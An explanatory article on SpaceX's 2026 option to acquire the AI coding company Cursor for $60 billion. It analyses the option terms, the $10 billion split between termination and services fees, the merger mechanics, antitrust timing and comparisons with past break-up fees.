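# The SpaceX–Cursor option of April 2026: a $60 billion purchase or a $10 billion payment

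## The two companies and the April 2026 announcement

In April 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, got the right to buy Cursor, the maker of an AI tool for writing software, for $60 billion. If SpaceX ended the arrangement without buying, it would owe Cursor $10 billion. SpaceX used the right in June, days after its shares began trading publicly, and completed the purchase on 14 August, paying in shares.

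A right of this kind is a call option, which allows but does not oblige the holder to buy something at a price fixed in advance. Someone with a one-year option to buy a house at $500,000 will use it if the house is worth $600,000 and let it lapse if the value falls to $400,000. The holder of an ordinary option pays for it at the start, whereas SpaceX owed its $10 billion only if the arrangement ended without a purchase.

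### Cursor

Cursor is a code editor, a program in which developers write and change software. The name also refers to the company that makes it, Anysphere, Inc., which four students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded in 2022. One of them, Michael Truell, was chief executive at the time of the deal. The company built the editor from a modified copy of Microsoft's Visual Studio Code. A developer types an instruction in ordinary English, and an AI agent searches the project's files, edits them and runs commands until the job is done. More than a million people used Cursor every day by April 2026, according to PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026). Futurum's *Why SpaceX-Cursor Works for Both* reports that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, use it.

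For much of this work, Cursor relied on language models from other companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Both also sold their own coding tools, Claude Code and Codex. Sacra's *SpaceX Buys Cursor to Own Coding Stack* describes the two companies as both suppliers and direct competitors to Cursor, and warns that they could reduce it to a thin layer over their own products. They set the price Cursor paid for their models, while their own tools got the same models at cost.

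OpenAI's startup fund led Cursor's first investment round, of $8 million, in 2023. OpenAI later held talks about buying the whole company before turning to Windsurf, a rival coding tool, according to CNBC's *OpenAI looked at buying Cursor creator* (2025). Cursor's leaders turned down two approaches from OpenAI because they wanted the company to stay independent, according to a report cited by Quartz (2026).

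Investors disagreed about whether Cursor could stay independent. Nusca (2026), in *SpaceX strikes a $60 billion deal for Cursor*, quotes a *Fortune* colleague's finding from the month before that some investors expected Cursor to go public, which would first require it to fix its "unit economics" (what a customer pays minus what serving that customer costs). Others expected a very large sale, perhaps to OpenAI.

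Cursor responded to the supplier problem by training its own model, so that it would not have to pay a competitor for the requests that model handled. It released Composer, its first model for multi-step coding work, in October 2025, and had released two more versions by March 2026. When it announced the SpaceX partnership, Cursor claimed that the latest version performed nearly as well as the best models "at a fraction of the cost".

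Training such models takes large numbers of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Cursor wrote that it had wanted to push its training much further but had been "bottlenecked by compute", meaning that it did not have enough computing capacity.

Cursor's valuation rose from $400 million in mid-2024 to $2.5 billion by January 2025, $9.9 billion that June, and $29.3 billion in November 2025, when it raised $2.3 billion, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX secures option to buy AI coding startup Cursor for $60B*. In April 2026 it was negotiating to raise another $2 billion at a valuation above $50 billion. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was expected to co-lead the round, and the chipmaker Nvidia and the investment firm Thrive Capital were expected to take part. SpaceX's $60 billion price was about twice Cursor's November valuation, but at most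 a fifth higher than the valuation under negotiation.

The usual measure of a young software company's size is annualized revenue, which is its recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A company that took in $170 million last month has annualized revenue of about $2 billion, even if it earned far less over the past twelve months. Cursor's annualized revenue passed $2 billion in February 2026. PitchBook still used the $2 billion figure in April, which put SpaceX's $60 billion price at 30 times annualized revenue.

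The true April figure was probably higher. By late May the reported rate was $3 billion. IDC's *SpaceX, Cursor, and the Race to Build the Best Coding LLM* (2026) puts it near $2.6 billion in mid-June, while Sacra estimated $4 billion for May. Because these press reports and analysts' estimates about a private company disagree, any multiple based on them is rough. The $60 billion price is about 23 times revenue at $2.6 billion and 15 times at $4 billion.

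Quartz repeats a report that Cursor's revenue was doubling about every two months. That fits the first half of 2025, when annualized revenue grew from $100 million in January to $500 million in June. It then took eight months to reach $2 billion, doubling every four months, so growth was still very fast but had slowed well before SpaceX agreed a price.

### SpaceX

In February 2026, SpaceX acquired xAI, Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok models, in a share exchange that valued the combined business at $1.25 trillion. xAI had merged with the social network X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025. SpaceX named its AI division SpaceXAI.

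Through xAI, SpaceX had Colossus and Colossus II, data centers in and around Memphis, Tennessee. Together they supply about one gigawatt of computing power, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended filing made in June before it listed its shares. In April SpaceX described Colossus as the equivalent of a million H100s, a widely used Nvidia GPU. The Next Web treats the million as a target. Asplund, in *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, counts more than 700,000 GPUs across the clusters. The figures need not conflict, since "H100 equivalent" measures computing power and a newer chip can count as more than one. By any of these counts, SpaceX had the computing power that Cursor lacked.

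SpaceX lacked a coding product that developers wanted. Tech Newsday's *SpaceX partners with Cursor to expand AI coding efforts* reports that Musk had acknowledged that Grok "is currently behind in coding". OpenAI's Codex had three million weekly users, and The Next Web judged that xAI had nothing comparable.

The venture investor Tunguz argued that success in this market requires computing power, models and distribution, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had all three. xAI had computing power and models, but demand for its models had dropped. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, xAI's traffic rose to nearly six trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a week in the autumn of 2025, then fell sharply by April. OpenRouter carries only a fraction of the world's AI use, so this is weak evidence about Grok as a whole, but it is better evidence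 about developers, whom Cursor served.

SpaceX was also about to sell shares to the public for the first time. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that the company filed confidentially for a listing on 1 April. Reuters reported on the day of the Cursor announcement that SpaceX aimed to raise $75 billion in June at a valuation of $1.75 trillion. SpaceX had lost $4.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $18.67 billion, mainly because of heavy spending on AI. Its AI division trailed rivals in one of the industry's most valuable markets, which was a weak point in its pitch to investors. According to The Next Web, an option on Cursor would strengthen the prospectus whether or not SpaceX used it.

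### Contacts before the deal

SpaceX hired two of Cursor's leaders before the April announcement. On 12 March Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, who had together led product engineering at Cursor, announced that they were leaving for xAI and SpaceX, where both would report directly to Musk, according to FinTech Weekly's *The Two Engineers Who Scaled Cursor to $2 Billion*. Woo and Wayt, who broke the story, gave the purpose in their headline, *XAI Hires Two Senior Leaders From Cursor to Catch Up on Coding*.

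xAI needed them. Business Today's *Amid xAI co-founder exits, Elon Musk poaches key engineers* (2026) names Zihang Dai and Guodong Zhang as the latest of its co-founders to go, and describes an effort to rebuild the company from the ground up. Musk presented the departures as part of a planned reorganization, telling staff that some people suit the early stage of a venture better than the later ones, as Fortune (2026) recounts.

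Cursor became a customer of xAI in mid-April, about a week before the option became public. It rented computing capacity and used tens of thousands of xAI's chips to train its newest model. This gave Cursor an early look at whether SpaceX could supply what it needed.

Microsoft also looked at buying Cursor but decided against a formal bid, Quartz reported, citing CNBC. Microsoft already had GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant with 4.7 million paying subscribers, and Windows Central's *Microsoft explored buying Cursor before SpaceX lined up a $60 billion deal* says Microsoft would stay focused on that product. It is not publicly known how far Microsoft got or what price it had in mind. If the report is right, a company with ample money and an obvious use for Cursor chose not to bid, which is some reason to doubt the claim that $60 billion was a bargain.

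Cursor was reportedly hours from closing its funding round when the SpaceX deal appeared, and the deal surprised the prospective investors, according to Quartz. CNBC reported the terms of the round on Sunday 19 April, and Cursor granted SpaceX its option the same day, which explains the surprise. Benzinga's *Why Did SpaceX Buy Cursor?* takes the option's date from the merger agreement that the two companies later signed. Cursor then dropped the round, according to a Bloomberg report cited in SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition* (2026).

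### The announcement of 21 April

SpaceX announced the arrangement on X on 21 April. It said the two companies were working together on "the world's best coding and knowledge work AI", combining Cursor's product and its reach among software engineers with the Colossus supercomputer. Cursor had given SpaceX the right to acquire it later in the year for $60 billion, or to pay $10 billion for their joint work. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026) described the deal as one of SpaceX's efforts to catch up with its rivals in coding tools.

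Minutes later the *New York Times*, citing two unnamed people, reported that SpaceX had agreed to buy Cursor for $50 billion. The price differed from the one in SpaceX's post, but the more important difference was that an agreement to buy would have committed SpaceX to the purchase, subject to the contract's conditions. The option committed only Cursor to a sale, and SpaceX could still decline. The *Times* revised its story to match SpaceX's post. The $50 billion figure may have come from the valuation in the funding round, which was close to that amount.

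Cursor's own statement that day described a computing partnership to train models in a few short paragraphs and did not mention SpaceX's option to buy the company. Truell wrote on X that he was "excited to partner with the SpaceX team to scale up Composer".

SpaceX's own wording could also be misread. Nusca took the "actual deal" to be a $10 billion collaboration plus a right to buy the company, which would mean that SpaceX spent the $10 billion in any case. SpaceX's June filing shows instead that the money was due if SpaceX ended the option, or if Cursor ended it over a serious breach by SpaceX. The $10 billion consisted of two separate fees under two contracts. PitchBook noted that SpaceX also did not say in its post whether the agreement was binding or whether another bidder could step in. The later merger agreement settles much of this, because it describes the option Cursor granted in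 April as exclusive.

### Timeline, April to November 2026

- 1 April: SpaceX filed confidentially with the US securities regulator to list its shares.
- 19 April: Cursor granted SpaceX the option.
- 21 April: SpaceX announced the arrangement on X.
- 20 May: SpaceX made its listing documents public.
- 12 June: SpaceX shares began trading on Nasdaq, after an offering priced at $135 a share, the figure confirmed in SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026).
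- 15 June: SpaceX completed the offering, with gross proceeds of about $85.7 billion according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026).
- 16 June: SpaceX exercised the option, two trading days after its market debut, and the companies signed the merger agreement.
- 14 August: SpaceX completed the purchase.
- 30 November: SpaceX renamed the Cursor app Grok Build.

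## The right to buy and how SpaceX used it

Cursor and SpaceX signed a confidentiality agreement on 6 April 2026 and the option agreement on 19 April. Before signing the option agreement, SpaceX examined Cursor's documents in an online data room. These details come from the merger agreement of 16 June, which is attached to SpaceX's *Form 8-K* (2026), a report that listed American companies file on major events. SpaceX did not attach the option agreement, so its terms have to be pieced together from the merger agreement and the prospectus for SpaceX's listing.

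The option gave SpaceX about eight more weeks to work with Cursor before it had to commit to paying $60 billion. Thirteen days would have been little time to examine a company at that price.

### What the option agreement provided

SpaceX alone could decide whether to buy, and Cursor consented in advance. Cursor's board approved the sale no later than the day the company signed the option. The sale also needed shareholders' support, and an option on a startup with many investors is worth much less if a few of them can hold out for a better price. Cursor therefore agreed to collect written consents from holders of most of the common stock owned by key people still working there, and from holders of most of the preferred stock, the class that venture investors usually own. Those consents invoked a "drag-along" clause in a January 2026 shareholder agreement. Such a clause lets a stated majority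 require the remaining shareholders to go along with a sale. Cursor also sought agreements from certain shareholders to support the sale and give proxies for their votes.

Either company could end the option. In its prospectus summary, SpaceX gives only one ground on which Cursor could do so, a material breach that SpaceX had failed to fix after notice. The summary does not cover what would happen if the option expired without either company acting.

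The summary also doesn't give an expiry date. In its announcement on X, SpaceX referred to a purchase "later this year", which suggests the end of 2026 at the latest, but the contract's terms may differ from the post.

It is also unclear how free Cursor was to raise money or talk to other buyers while the option was open. The option was exclusive, so Cursor could not grant the same right to anyone else, but it may still have been able to sell new shares or discuss a sale with another company. The merger agreement restricts both, but only from 16 June.

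In practice, the option made both a rival bid and a new investment unattractive. A rival bidder would have been negotiating for a company that SpaceX could buy for $60 billion whenever it chose. A new investor at the $50 billion valuation Cursor had been discussing in April could have gained at most a fifth if SpaceX bought, because the $60 billion covered the whole company, including any new shares. Given those terms, one would expect Cursor to drop its funding round, as it did, whether or not the contract required it.

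### How the option differs from other deal contracts

The contracts that companies use on the way to a sale differ mainly in who has to go through with it.

| Contract | Must the owner sell? | Must the buyer buy? |
|---|---|---|
| Call option | Yes, if the holder exercises it | No |
| Signed merger agreement | Yes, once the conditions are met | Yes, once the conditions are met |
| Letter of intent | Usually not | Usually not |
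| Right of first refusal | Only to the holder first, and only if the owner decides to sell | No |

A letter of intent records the terms that two companies hope to agree on. It often commits them to confidentiality or a period of exclusive talks, but usually leaves both free to abandon the sale. A right of first refusal lets the owner decide whether to sell at all. If SpaceX had held only that right, Cursor could have stayed independent indefinitely, and SpaceX could have exercised it only when Cursor accepted someone else's offer.

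For Cursor, the option was much closer to a signed merger than to either of these. The two companies seem to have written most of the merger agreement in April, so there was little left to negotiate when SpaceX exercised the option. The schedules of exceptions to each side's promises bear the date of the option agreement, and a sample calculation of the price assumes a closing on 10 April, before the option existed. The text also has one version for if SpaceX had completed its listing by the time it signed and another for if it had not. A contract drafted from scratch in mid-June would not have needed the second version.

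### Why the exercise came after the listing

SpaceX gave no reason for the timing in its filings. The Next Web's point about the prospectus is an outsider's interpretation of why SpaceX wanted the option, and doesn't explain when SpaceX exercised it. The contract shows what the listing changed, and two of those changes favored waiting.

Under Rule 3-05 of the SEC's Regulation S-X, a company selling shares to the public must include financial statements for a business it has bought, or will probably buy, if that business is large enough relative to the company. For a pending purchase, the usual threshold is 50% on any of several tests. One test compares the purchase price with the buyer's market value, and $60 billion is about 3.4% of the $1.75 trillion valuation that SpaceX was seeking. But a company whose shares do not yet trade has no market value, so the rule uses its total assets instead,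 which for SpaceX are a far smaller figure. The purchase could therefore count as very large if tested the week before a listing, but minor a week after it.

The merger agreement shows that both companies had planned for this. If SpaceX signed while still private, Cursor had to supply financial information for the listing documents and help obtain its auditors' consent to using it. Until it listed, SpaceX could cancel the merger if Cursor missed the deadlines for the required accounts. After the listing, Cursor still had to provide accounts, but a delay could no longer hold up the offering.

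The rule covers probable purchases as well as signed ones, so it could still apply while SpaceX waited. SpaceX had to describe the option in its prospectus, and did, referring to the payment for an acquisition of Cursor, "if any".

The listing also changed what Cursor's shareholders would receive. SpaceX intended to pay in its own shares. Before the listing, those shares had no public market, and SpaceX would have had to value them by its latest quarterly appraisal for tax purposes. After the listing, Cursor's shareholders got shares of a class that traded on Nasdaq, valued at a price based on recent trading, though the contract still limited how soon they could sell. Shareholders giving up a fast-growing company had good reason to prefer this arrangement.

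The listing also meant SpaceX could no longer pay the $10 billion in shares if it decided not to buy Cursor. As a public company it had to pay in cash, though this mattered less because it had just raised about $85.7 billion.

Under the contract, SpaceX counted as public only if, on the day of signing, it had completed its offering and its stock was trading. Trading began on Friday 12 June, but the offering did not close until Monday 15 June, when about 103 million preferred shares converted to common stock, according to SpaceX's *Form 8-K* (2026) on the conversion. The merger agreement is dated 16 June, the first day on which SpaceX had clearly met both requirements, and SpaceX filed it at 6:30 that morning.

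The speed of the signing suggests that SpaceX had been waiting for the listing, but none of this proves that disclosure or payment was the motive. SpaceX may also have wanted to see how investors valued its shares before spending them, or to keep a very large acquisition from distracting buyers of the offering.

### The exercise and the merger agreement

SpaceX announced on 16 June that it had exercised the option, according to *Kirkland Advises Cursor on $60 Billion Acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), by Cursor's law firm, Kirkland & Ellis. SpaceX had exercised it slightly earlier, but the merger agreement gives the timing only as "prior to the date hereof". It probably did so in the first half of June, since that month's version of the prospectus still treated the purchase as a possibility.

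From April until it exercised the option, SpaceX could choose between buying Cursor and paying it $10 billion. Signing the merger agreement largely passed that choice to Cursor. If the conditions were met and SpaceX still refused to close, Cursor could either ask a Texas court to order SpaceX to complete the purchase or end the agreement and take $10 billion, but not both.

Cursor agreed not to solicit or discuss a competing offer before the closing, with no exception for a higher bid. It also had to tell SpaceX within 48 hours of any approach and name the bidder. Competing offers included any purchase of 10% or more of a class of Cursor's shares, which would include a large funding round. They also included a license of any important Cursor technology, so a rival could not get around the merger by licensing the technology and hiring Cursor's staff.

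Other limits applied to the running of the business. Without SpaceX's consent, Cursor could not:

- issue new shares, apart from those due under existing employee awards
- borrow money
- buy another business for $5 million or more
- hire anyone at a base salary above $500,000

SpaceX could not unreasonably withhold consent, and Cursor could treat a request as approved if SpaceX did not refuse it within five business days. Merger agreements normally include such restrictions to keep the seller from changing the company between signing and closing, when the price is fixed but the buyer does not yet own the business.

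Cursor's shareholders had to approve the merger by a majority of the voting power within 48 hours of signing, or SpaceX could cancel it. Cursor had been collecting consents since April, so the approval was close to a formality. Shareholders who had not consented were to receive an information statement within ten business days, along with a request to waive their appraisal rights. Under Delaware law, those rights let a dissenting shareholder ask a court to set a fair price for the shares. SpaceX's shareholders had no further vote.

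### How X67 merged into Cursor

SpaceX acquired Cursor through a merger rather than by buying shares from each holder. It used X67 Inc., a wholly owned Delaware company created only for this deal. At the closing, X67 merged into Cursor and ceased to exist, and Cursor became a wholly owned subsidiary of SpaceX. Each Cursor share became a right to receive SpaceX Class A shares, under a formula based on the average closing price, and SpaceX's X67 stock became the stock of Cursor.

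Lawyers call this a reverse triangular merger. It is "triangular" because it involves a buyer, its subsidiary and a target, and "reverse" because the target survives the merger. The form has two practical advantages here. Anysphere, Inc. remained the same legal person, so it kept its customer contracts, leases and licenses, usually without having to transfer each one, though some contracts require consent when a company changes owners. A merger also converts all the shares at once, including those of shareholders who never signed anything.

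The companies also designed the merger to count as a "reorganization" for US tax purposes. In general, shareholders who swap stock in a reorganization owe no tax on their gain until they sell the new shares. SpaceX agreed, subject to some conditions, to merge Cursor a second time, into a limited liability company, if the lawyers could not confirm that tax treatment for the first merger alone.

### The conditions for closing

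Neither company had to close the purchase until the antitrust waiting period ended, or while a court order or law blocked it. The contract also required clearance in certain other jurisdictions, listed in a schedule that SpaceX left out of its filing. Cursor could refuse to close if Nasdaq had not authorized the listing of the new shares, and either company could refuse if the other had broken its promises in an important way.

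Each company could also refuse if the other had suffered a "material adverse effect" since 19 April, the date of the option. The term is standard for serious and lasting damage to a business, and its exceptions determine which company bears which risk. A general market fall did not count unless it hit one company disproportionately. A missed forecast did not count by itself, and neither did a drop in SpaceX's share price.

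One exception concerned Cursor's dependence on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The contract excludes harm caused by the announcement of the deal, including its effect on suppliers and on "business or model partners". If Anthropic had stopped supplying models to Cursor because SpaceX was buying it, SpaceX could not have used the damage as a material adverse effect to get out of the purchase.

The companies gave themselves 270 days, until 13 March 2027, to meet these conditions. If only antitrust clearance was missing by then, either company could extend the deadline by up to 90 days, and only SpaceX could then add up to 90 more. Together, the extensions could have moved the deadline into September 2027. If antitrust law stopped the purchase, SpaceX would owe $4 billion instead of $10 billion.

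### Merger review

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, the parties to a large acquisition must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, then wait, normally 30 days, before completing it. If the reviewing agency wants to investigate further, it issues a "second request" for documents, which commonly adds months.

The law applies to the acquisition of voting shares. An option holder has no votes until it exercises the option, so granting an option does not normally require a filing, but exercising it does. An option that gave the holder so much control that it in effect already owned the company could be treated differently. SpaceX's deal followed the normal pattern. The merger agreement required both companies to file within 20 business days of 16 June, a deadline that fell in mid-July.

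As a result, SpaceX had an exclusive right to buy Cursor, and Cursor was training models on SpaceX's chips, for about eight weeks before either company faced a deadline to file. No waiting period delayed the partnership during that time, although the agencies could still have investigated the agreement under the general antitrust laws, which apply whether or not anyone has filed.

Two sets of rules limited what the companies could do together before the closing. The 1976 act forbids a buyer to take control of the target during the waiting period, a violation lawyers call gun-jumping. The ban on agreements between competitors also applies until the two become one company. SpaceX and Cursor both sold AI for writing code, so they could not agree on prices or divide up customers while the merger was pending. The contract reflects these limits by allowing SpaceX to use what it learned from Cursor's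 records only for purposes related to completing the deal, and by allowing the companies to restrict sensitive material in the antitrust review to outside lawyers.

Joint technical work is easier to defend when it rests on a commercial contract that would make sense without the merger. The compute agreement was such a contract. Under it, SpaceX supplied computing capacity and the two companies worked together on existing models, including Grok. They released a result of this work, Grok 4.6, on Wednesday 12 August, two days before the merger closed. The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* reports that Cursor pointed to it as an early look at what the two could build.

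The course of the review has to be inferred from the timetable. The companies closed 59 days after signing, which they could not lawfully have done before the waiting period ended. A second request is very unlikely in so short a time. The contract required them to close within four business days after the last condition was met, unless they agreed on another date, which suggests that the last condition was met between 10 and 14 August. A filing made shortly before the mid-July deadline, followed by the standard 30-day wait, would fit those dates. The last condition could also have been an approval from another country.

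That is quick for a $60 billion purchase, but the result is not very surprising. Cursor's strongest rivals included Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and SpaceX's own coding product was weak, so the merger removed little existing competition between the two companies. A regulator worried about this deal would more likely have asked whether SpaceX might favor Grok inside Cursor or deny computing capacity to Cursor's rivals. Those cases are harder to bring than one against a merger of two market leaders.

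### Completion on 14 August

The purchase took effect on 14 August, according to a regulatory filing cited in Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026). It came 117 days after Cursor granted the option and fell in the third quarter, as SpaceX had forecast in June.

Cursor was still making acquisitions just before the merger closed. On 13 August it announced that Firetiger had joined it, according to The Next Web. The merger agreement required SpaceX's consent for any acquisition of $5 million or more, so either Firetiger cost less than that or SpaceX had agreed to the purchase, at least by not objecting.

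Cursor's post about the closing gave no price and announced no change of leadership.

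## The $10 billion payment and its two parts

Because SpaceX completed the purchase, it never had to pay Cursor the $10 billion. Press reports nevertheless described the sum in several incompatible ways, mostly because they treated it as a single payment. In its amended prospectus, SpaceX set out two fees, each under a different contract:

- a termination fee of $1.5 billion under the option agreement
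- a deferred services fee of $8.5 billion under the compute agreement

"Deferred" here means that Cursor would do the work first and get the money later, and only if the option ended without a purchase.

### When SpaceX would have owed the money

Both fees fell due together, in either of two situations:

- SpaceX decided to terminate the option agreement.
- SpaceX committed a material breach of the option agreement and did not fix it after notice, and Cursor decided to terminate.

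Cursor therefore could not collect $10 billion just by changing its mind about the sale. But the second trigger protected Cursor, because without it SpaceX could have broken the agreement, waited for Cursor to leave and owed nothing.

If the fees had fallen due before the listing, SpaceX could have paid them in Class A shares. These would have been much less useful to Cursor than cash, because Cursor could not have readily sold them and would still have needed cash for salaries and computing. If SpaceX had cancelled in May, Cursor might have received about 0.6% of SpaceX in shares, at the $1.75 trillion valuation then under discussion. *SpaceX’s IPO filing is full of surprises* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that Cursor had $2.7 billion in cash at the end of its fiscal year, so it would not have run out immediately.

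The fees were payable to Cursor itself, while the $60 billion was for its shareholders. If SpaceX had decided not to buy Cursor, the shareholders would have kept their shares, and the company would have had up to $10 billion more in assets, before tax.

### What the published terms leave open

SpaceX's summary of the terms gives no expiry date for the option. According to ABI Research's *SpaceX Signs US$60 Billion Merger Agreement with Cursor* (2026), SpaceX had 30 days after its listing to use the option, which would have put the deadline in mid-July. But Bloomberg's earlier *SpaceX Is Planning to Buy Startup Cursor 30 Days After IPO* (2026) described the 30 days as SpaceX's planned timing for the acquisition, not as a deadline.

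The option agreement probably treated expiry like a termination, but SpaceX has not published the clause. Otherwise, SpaceX could have avoided the whole $10 billion by letting the option expire instead of terminating, and Cursor's lawyers are unlikely to have missed that. In its April post, SpaceX also presented buying Cursor and paying $10 billion as the only two outcomes.

It is also unclear what a breach of the compute agreement would have meant, because the second trigger refers to a breach of the option agreement. If SpaceX had failed to deliver the promised chips, Cursor might have had a claim under the compute agreement but no right to either fee.

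The summary doesn't mention a blocked purchase either. The June merger agreement sets a $4 billion payment for that case, which includes a "Modified Deferred Services Fee", a term taken from the compute agreement. So by June the compute agreement provided for a smaller payment. The companies may have agreed to this in April or added it later.

### Common misreadings

Neither of the two fees that made up the $10 billion was due during the partnership, though some readers thought Cursor would get the money at the start. The Next Web described one of Cursor's two possible outcomes as "$10 billion in near-term cash for the collaboration", which could suggest payment while the companies worked together. In April, Cursor gave up a $2 billion funding round in exchange for computing capacity and a conditional claim on SpaceX, with no disclosed cash payment for granting the option.

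More commonly, the whole sum was described as a break-up fee. Fortune (2026) called it "a $10 billion termination fee" when the prospectus came out, and Bloomberg and ABI Research also described a single $10 billion breakup fee. This makes the contractual termination fee nearly seven times its actual size, though it is a reasonable shorthand for what SpaceX stood to lose. Garfinkle reported that Cursor would get $1.5 billion if the deal failed, but left out the other $8.5 billion. Tully (2026), in *A single new sentence in SpaceX’s amended IPO filing*, correctly included both parts, describing "a total of $10 billion in breakup and service fees".

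SpaceX paid $60 billion in shares for Cursor and did not pay either fee, so it would also be wrong to add the $10 billion and put the price at $70 billion. That total would follow only from Nusca's early reading, in which SpaceX owed the $10 billion whether or not it bought Cursor.

A second $10 billion figure, from PitchBook, may have added to the confusion. PitchBook split the $60 billion price into the $50 billion valuation Cursor had been negotiating with investors and a $10 billion "risk premium". That premium is PitchBook's explanation of the price and is unrelated to the $10 billion in fees.

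### Was it the largest break-up fee ever?

PitchBook wrote in April that if the joint training failed, SpaceX would pay $10 billion "for consulting work and the largest breakup fee in history". It gave no other fees for comparison. Whether the fee would be the largest depends on which part of the $10 billion counts as a breakup fee, and on whether the comparison is with fees promised or fees paid.

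A fee that the buyer owes if a deal fails is usually called a reverse termination fee, because in most public mergers the better-known fee runs from the seller to the buyer. Several earlier deals had large ones:

| Buyer and target | Year agreed | Price | Buyer's fee | Fee as share of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Motorola Mobility | 2011 | $12.5 billion | $2.5 billion | 20% |
| AT&T, T-Mobile USA | 2011 | $39 billion | $3 billion in cash, plus other assets | 7.7%, cash only |
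| Verizon, Vodafone's stake in Verizon Wireless | 2013 | $130 billion | $10 billion | 7.7% |
| Elon Musk, Twitter | 2022 | $44 billion | $1 billion | 2.3% |
| SpaceX, Cursor: termination fee | 2026 | $60 billion | $1.5 billion | 2.5% |
| SpaceX, Cursor: both fees | 2026 | $60 billion | $10 billion | 16.7% |

The $1.5 billion termination fee is far below the record. As a share of the purchase price, it is close to the fee Musk agreed to pay if his purchase of Twitter failed.

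The two fees together equal the $10 billion that Verizon agreed in 2013 to pay Vodafone if it could not finance its purchase. Verizon would have owed smaller fees if the deal had failed in other ways. It raised the money and closed the deal in 2014. As a share of the purchase price, SpaceX's total is more than twice Verizon's but below Google's 20%.

PitchBook has a better case if it meant fees actually paid. AT&T paid $3 billion in cash and also provided wireless spectrum and a roaming agreement after US regulators opposed its purchase of T-Mobile. A $10 billion payment to Cursor would have been far larger, although under the contract most of it would have been a services fee.

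The trigger for SpaceX's payment was also unusual. Google and AT&T mainly promised to pay if regulators blocked their deals, and Verizon's largest fee applied if its financing failed. Musk's $1 billion fee did not give him a general right to leave the Twitter deal, and when he tried to leave, Twitter sued to make him complete it. SpaceX could decline to buy Cursor for any reason until it exercised its option, and it would owe a known amount. The $10 billion was therefore closer to a fee for declining the purchase than to compensation for a failed deal.

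### What the June merger agreement changed

SpaceX and Cursor kept the $10 billion in the merger agreement, but only Cursor could now end the deal and claim it. Cursor could do so if SpaceX left a serious breach unfixed or failed to close once the conditions were met. In the second case, Cursor first had to give SpaceX three business days' notice and confirm that it was ready to complete the merger.

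The agreement, which SpaceX filed on 16 June, also contains an exception that the prospectus summary omits. Cursor would lose the entire $10 billion if SpaceX had ended the compute agreement, or was entitled to end it, over a "Specified Material Breach". That term is defined in the compute agreement, which SpaceX did not attach. The exception gave Cursor a strong reason to keep meeting its obligations under the technical partnership even after the sale was agreed.

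Both the $10 billion and the $4 billion for a purchase stopped by antitrust law kept the proportions from April:

| Reason the merger failed | Termination fee (15%) | Services fee (85%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's uncured breach or failure to close | $1.5 billion | $8.5 billion | $10 billion |
| Antitrust law, with the other conditions met | $0.6 billion | $3.4 billion | $4 billion |

SpaceX would have owed nothing if the companies had agreed to cancel, if Cursor had committed a serious breach, or if a court had permanently blocked the merger for reasons unrelated to antitrust. Cursor could not collect both totals in any case.

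The termination fee was now payable under the merger agreement, which replaced the companies' earlier agreements on the same subject. The services fee was still payable under the compute agreement, which remained in force. SpaceX had 15 business days to pay either total.

Payment would also have barred Cursor and its shareholders from claiming further damages over the failed merger, even if they had lost more than $10 billion. The penalty for paying late was weak. If Cursor had sued for the money and won, SpaceX would have owed interest and legal costs, but only up to $10 million in total. At a 6% rate, interest on $10 billion is about $1.6 million a day, so interest alone would have reached that limit in about six days.

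The right to either total ended when the merger took effect on 14 August, because neither company could terminate the agreement after that.

### Why the companies split the payment

Under the merger agreement, the companies must treat 15% of the $10 billion as a termination fee and 85% as a deferred payment for Cursor's services. Neither company has explained the split. Cursor did work for SpaceX under the compute agreement, including work on Grok, so describing the 85% as payment for services had some basis.

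The size of the services fee is harder to explain as payment for that work. About eight weeks passed between the option and the merger agreement. If SpaceX had cancelled then, the fee would have come to roughly $1 billion a week, while Cursor's annualized revenue in February was about $2 billion. SpaceX disclosed no schedule under which the fee would grow as Cursor did more work.

The fee for a blocked merger looks even less like a payment for work, which would normally rise with the amount of work. An antitrust fight could have kept the two companies working together into 2027, yet if the merger had then been blocked, Cursor would have received $3.4 billion for its services instead of $8.5 billion. The payment depended on why the purchase failed, as a break-up fee does.

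SpaceX owed no services fee if it bought Cursor, but this is weaker evidence, because it would have made little sense for SpaceX to pay billions of dollars to a company it was about to own.

Under the published terms, the two fees were also due at the same time and would be reduced or eliminated together, so splitting them made no difference to how much SpaceX would pay or when. The more likely reasons for the split are that it could matter to a court, a tax authority or an accountant, though all of these are inferences.

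American courts generally refuse to enforce a sum fixed in advance for breaking a contract if it works as a punishment and is not a reasonable estimate of the harm. The companies clearly had this rule in mind, since the merger agreement describes both totals as "liquidated damages and not penalties", the standard wording for a permitted estimate. A $1.5 billion fee is easier to defend than a $10 billion one, and a separate fee for services gives Cursor another ground for claiming the rest. But the companies blurred this distinction by applying the phrase to the whole $10 billion, including the part they call payment for services. They may not have needed the distinction, since Cursor had dropped a funding round and stood to lose a $60 billion sale, which made $10 billion a defensible estimate of its loss. Also, under the April terms, SpaceX would usually have owed the money for using a right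 to leave, which courts do not generally treat as a breach.

For tax purposes, a business can usually deduct what it pays for services from its ordinary income. But tax authorities may treat a payment for failing to buy shares as a capital loss, which a company can set only against capital gains. The Internal Revenue Service took that position on the roughly $1.6 billion the drugmaker AbbVie paid after abandoning its purchase of Shire in 2014. The US Tax Court ruled for AbbVie in 2025, but that case concerned a merger agreement. SpaceX held an option, and tax law generally treats the loss on an unused option to buy shares as a capital loss. Putting 85% of the money under a services contract would have given SpaceX a better argument for deducting that portion, although a tax authority could still have disputed that the money was for services.

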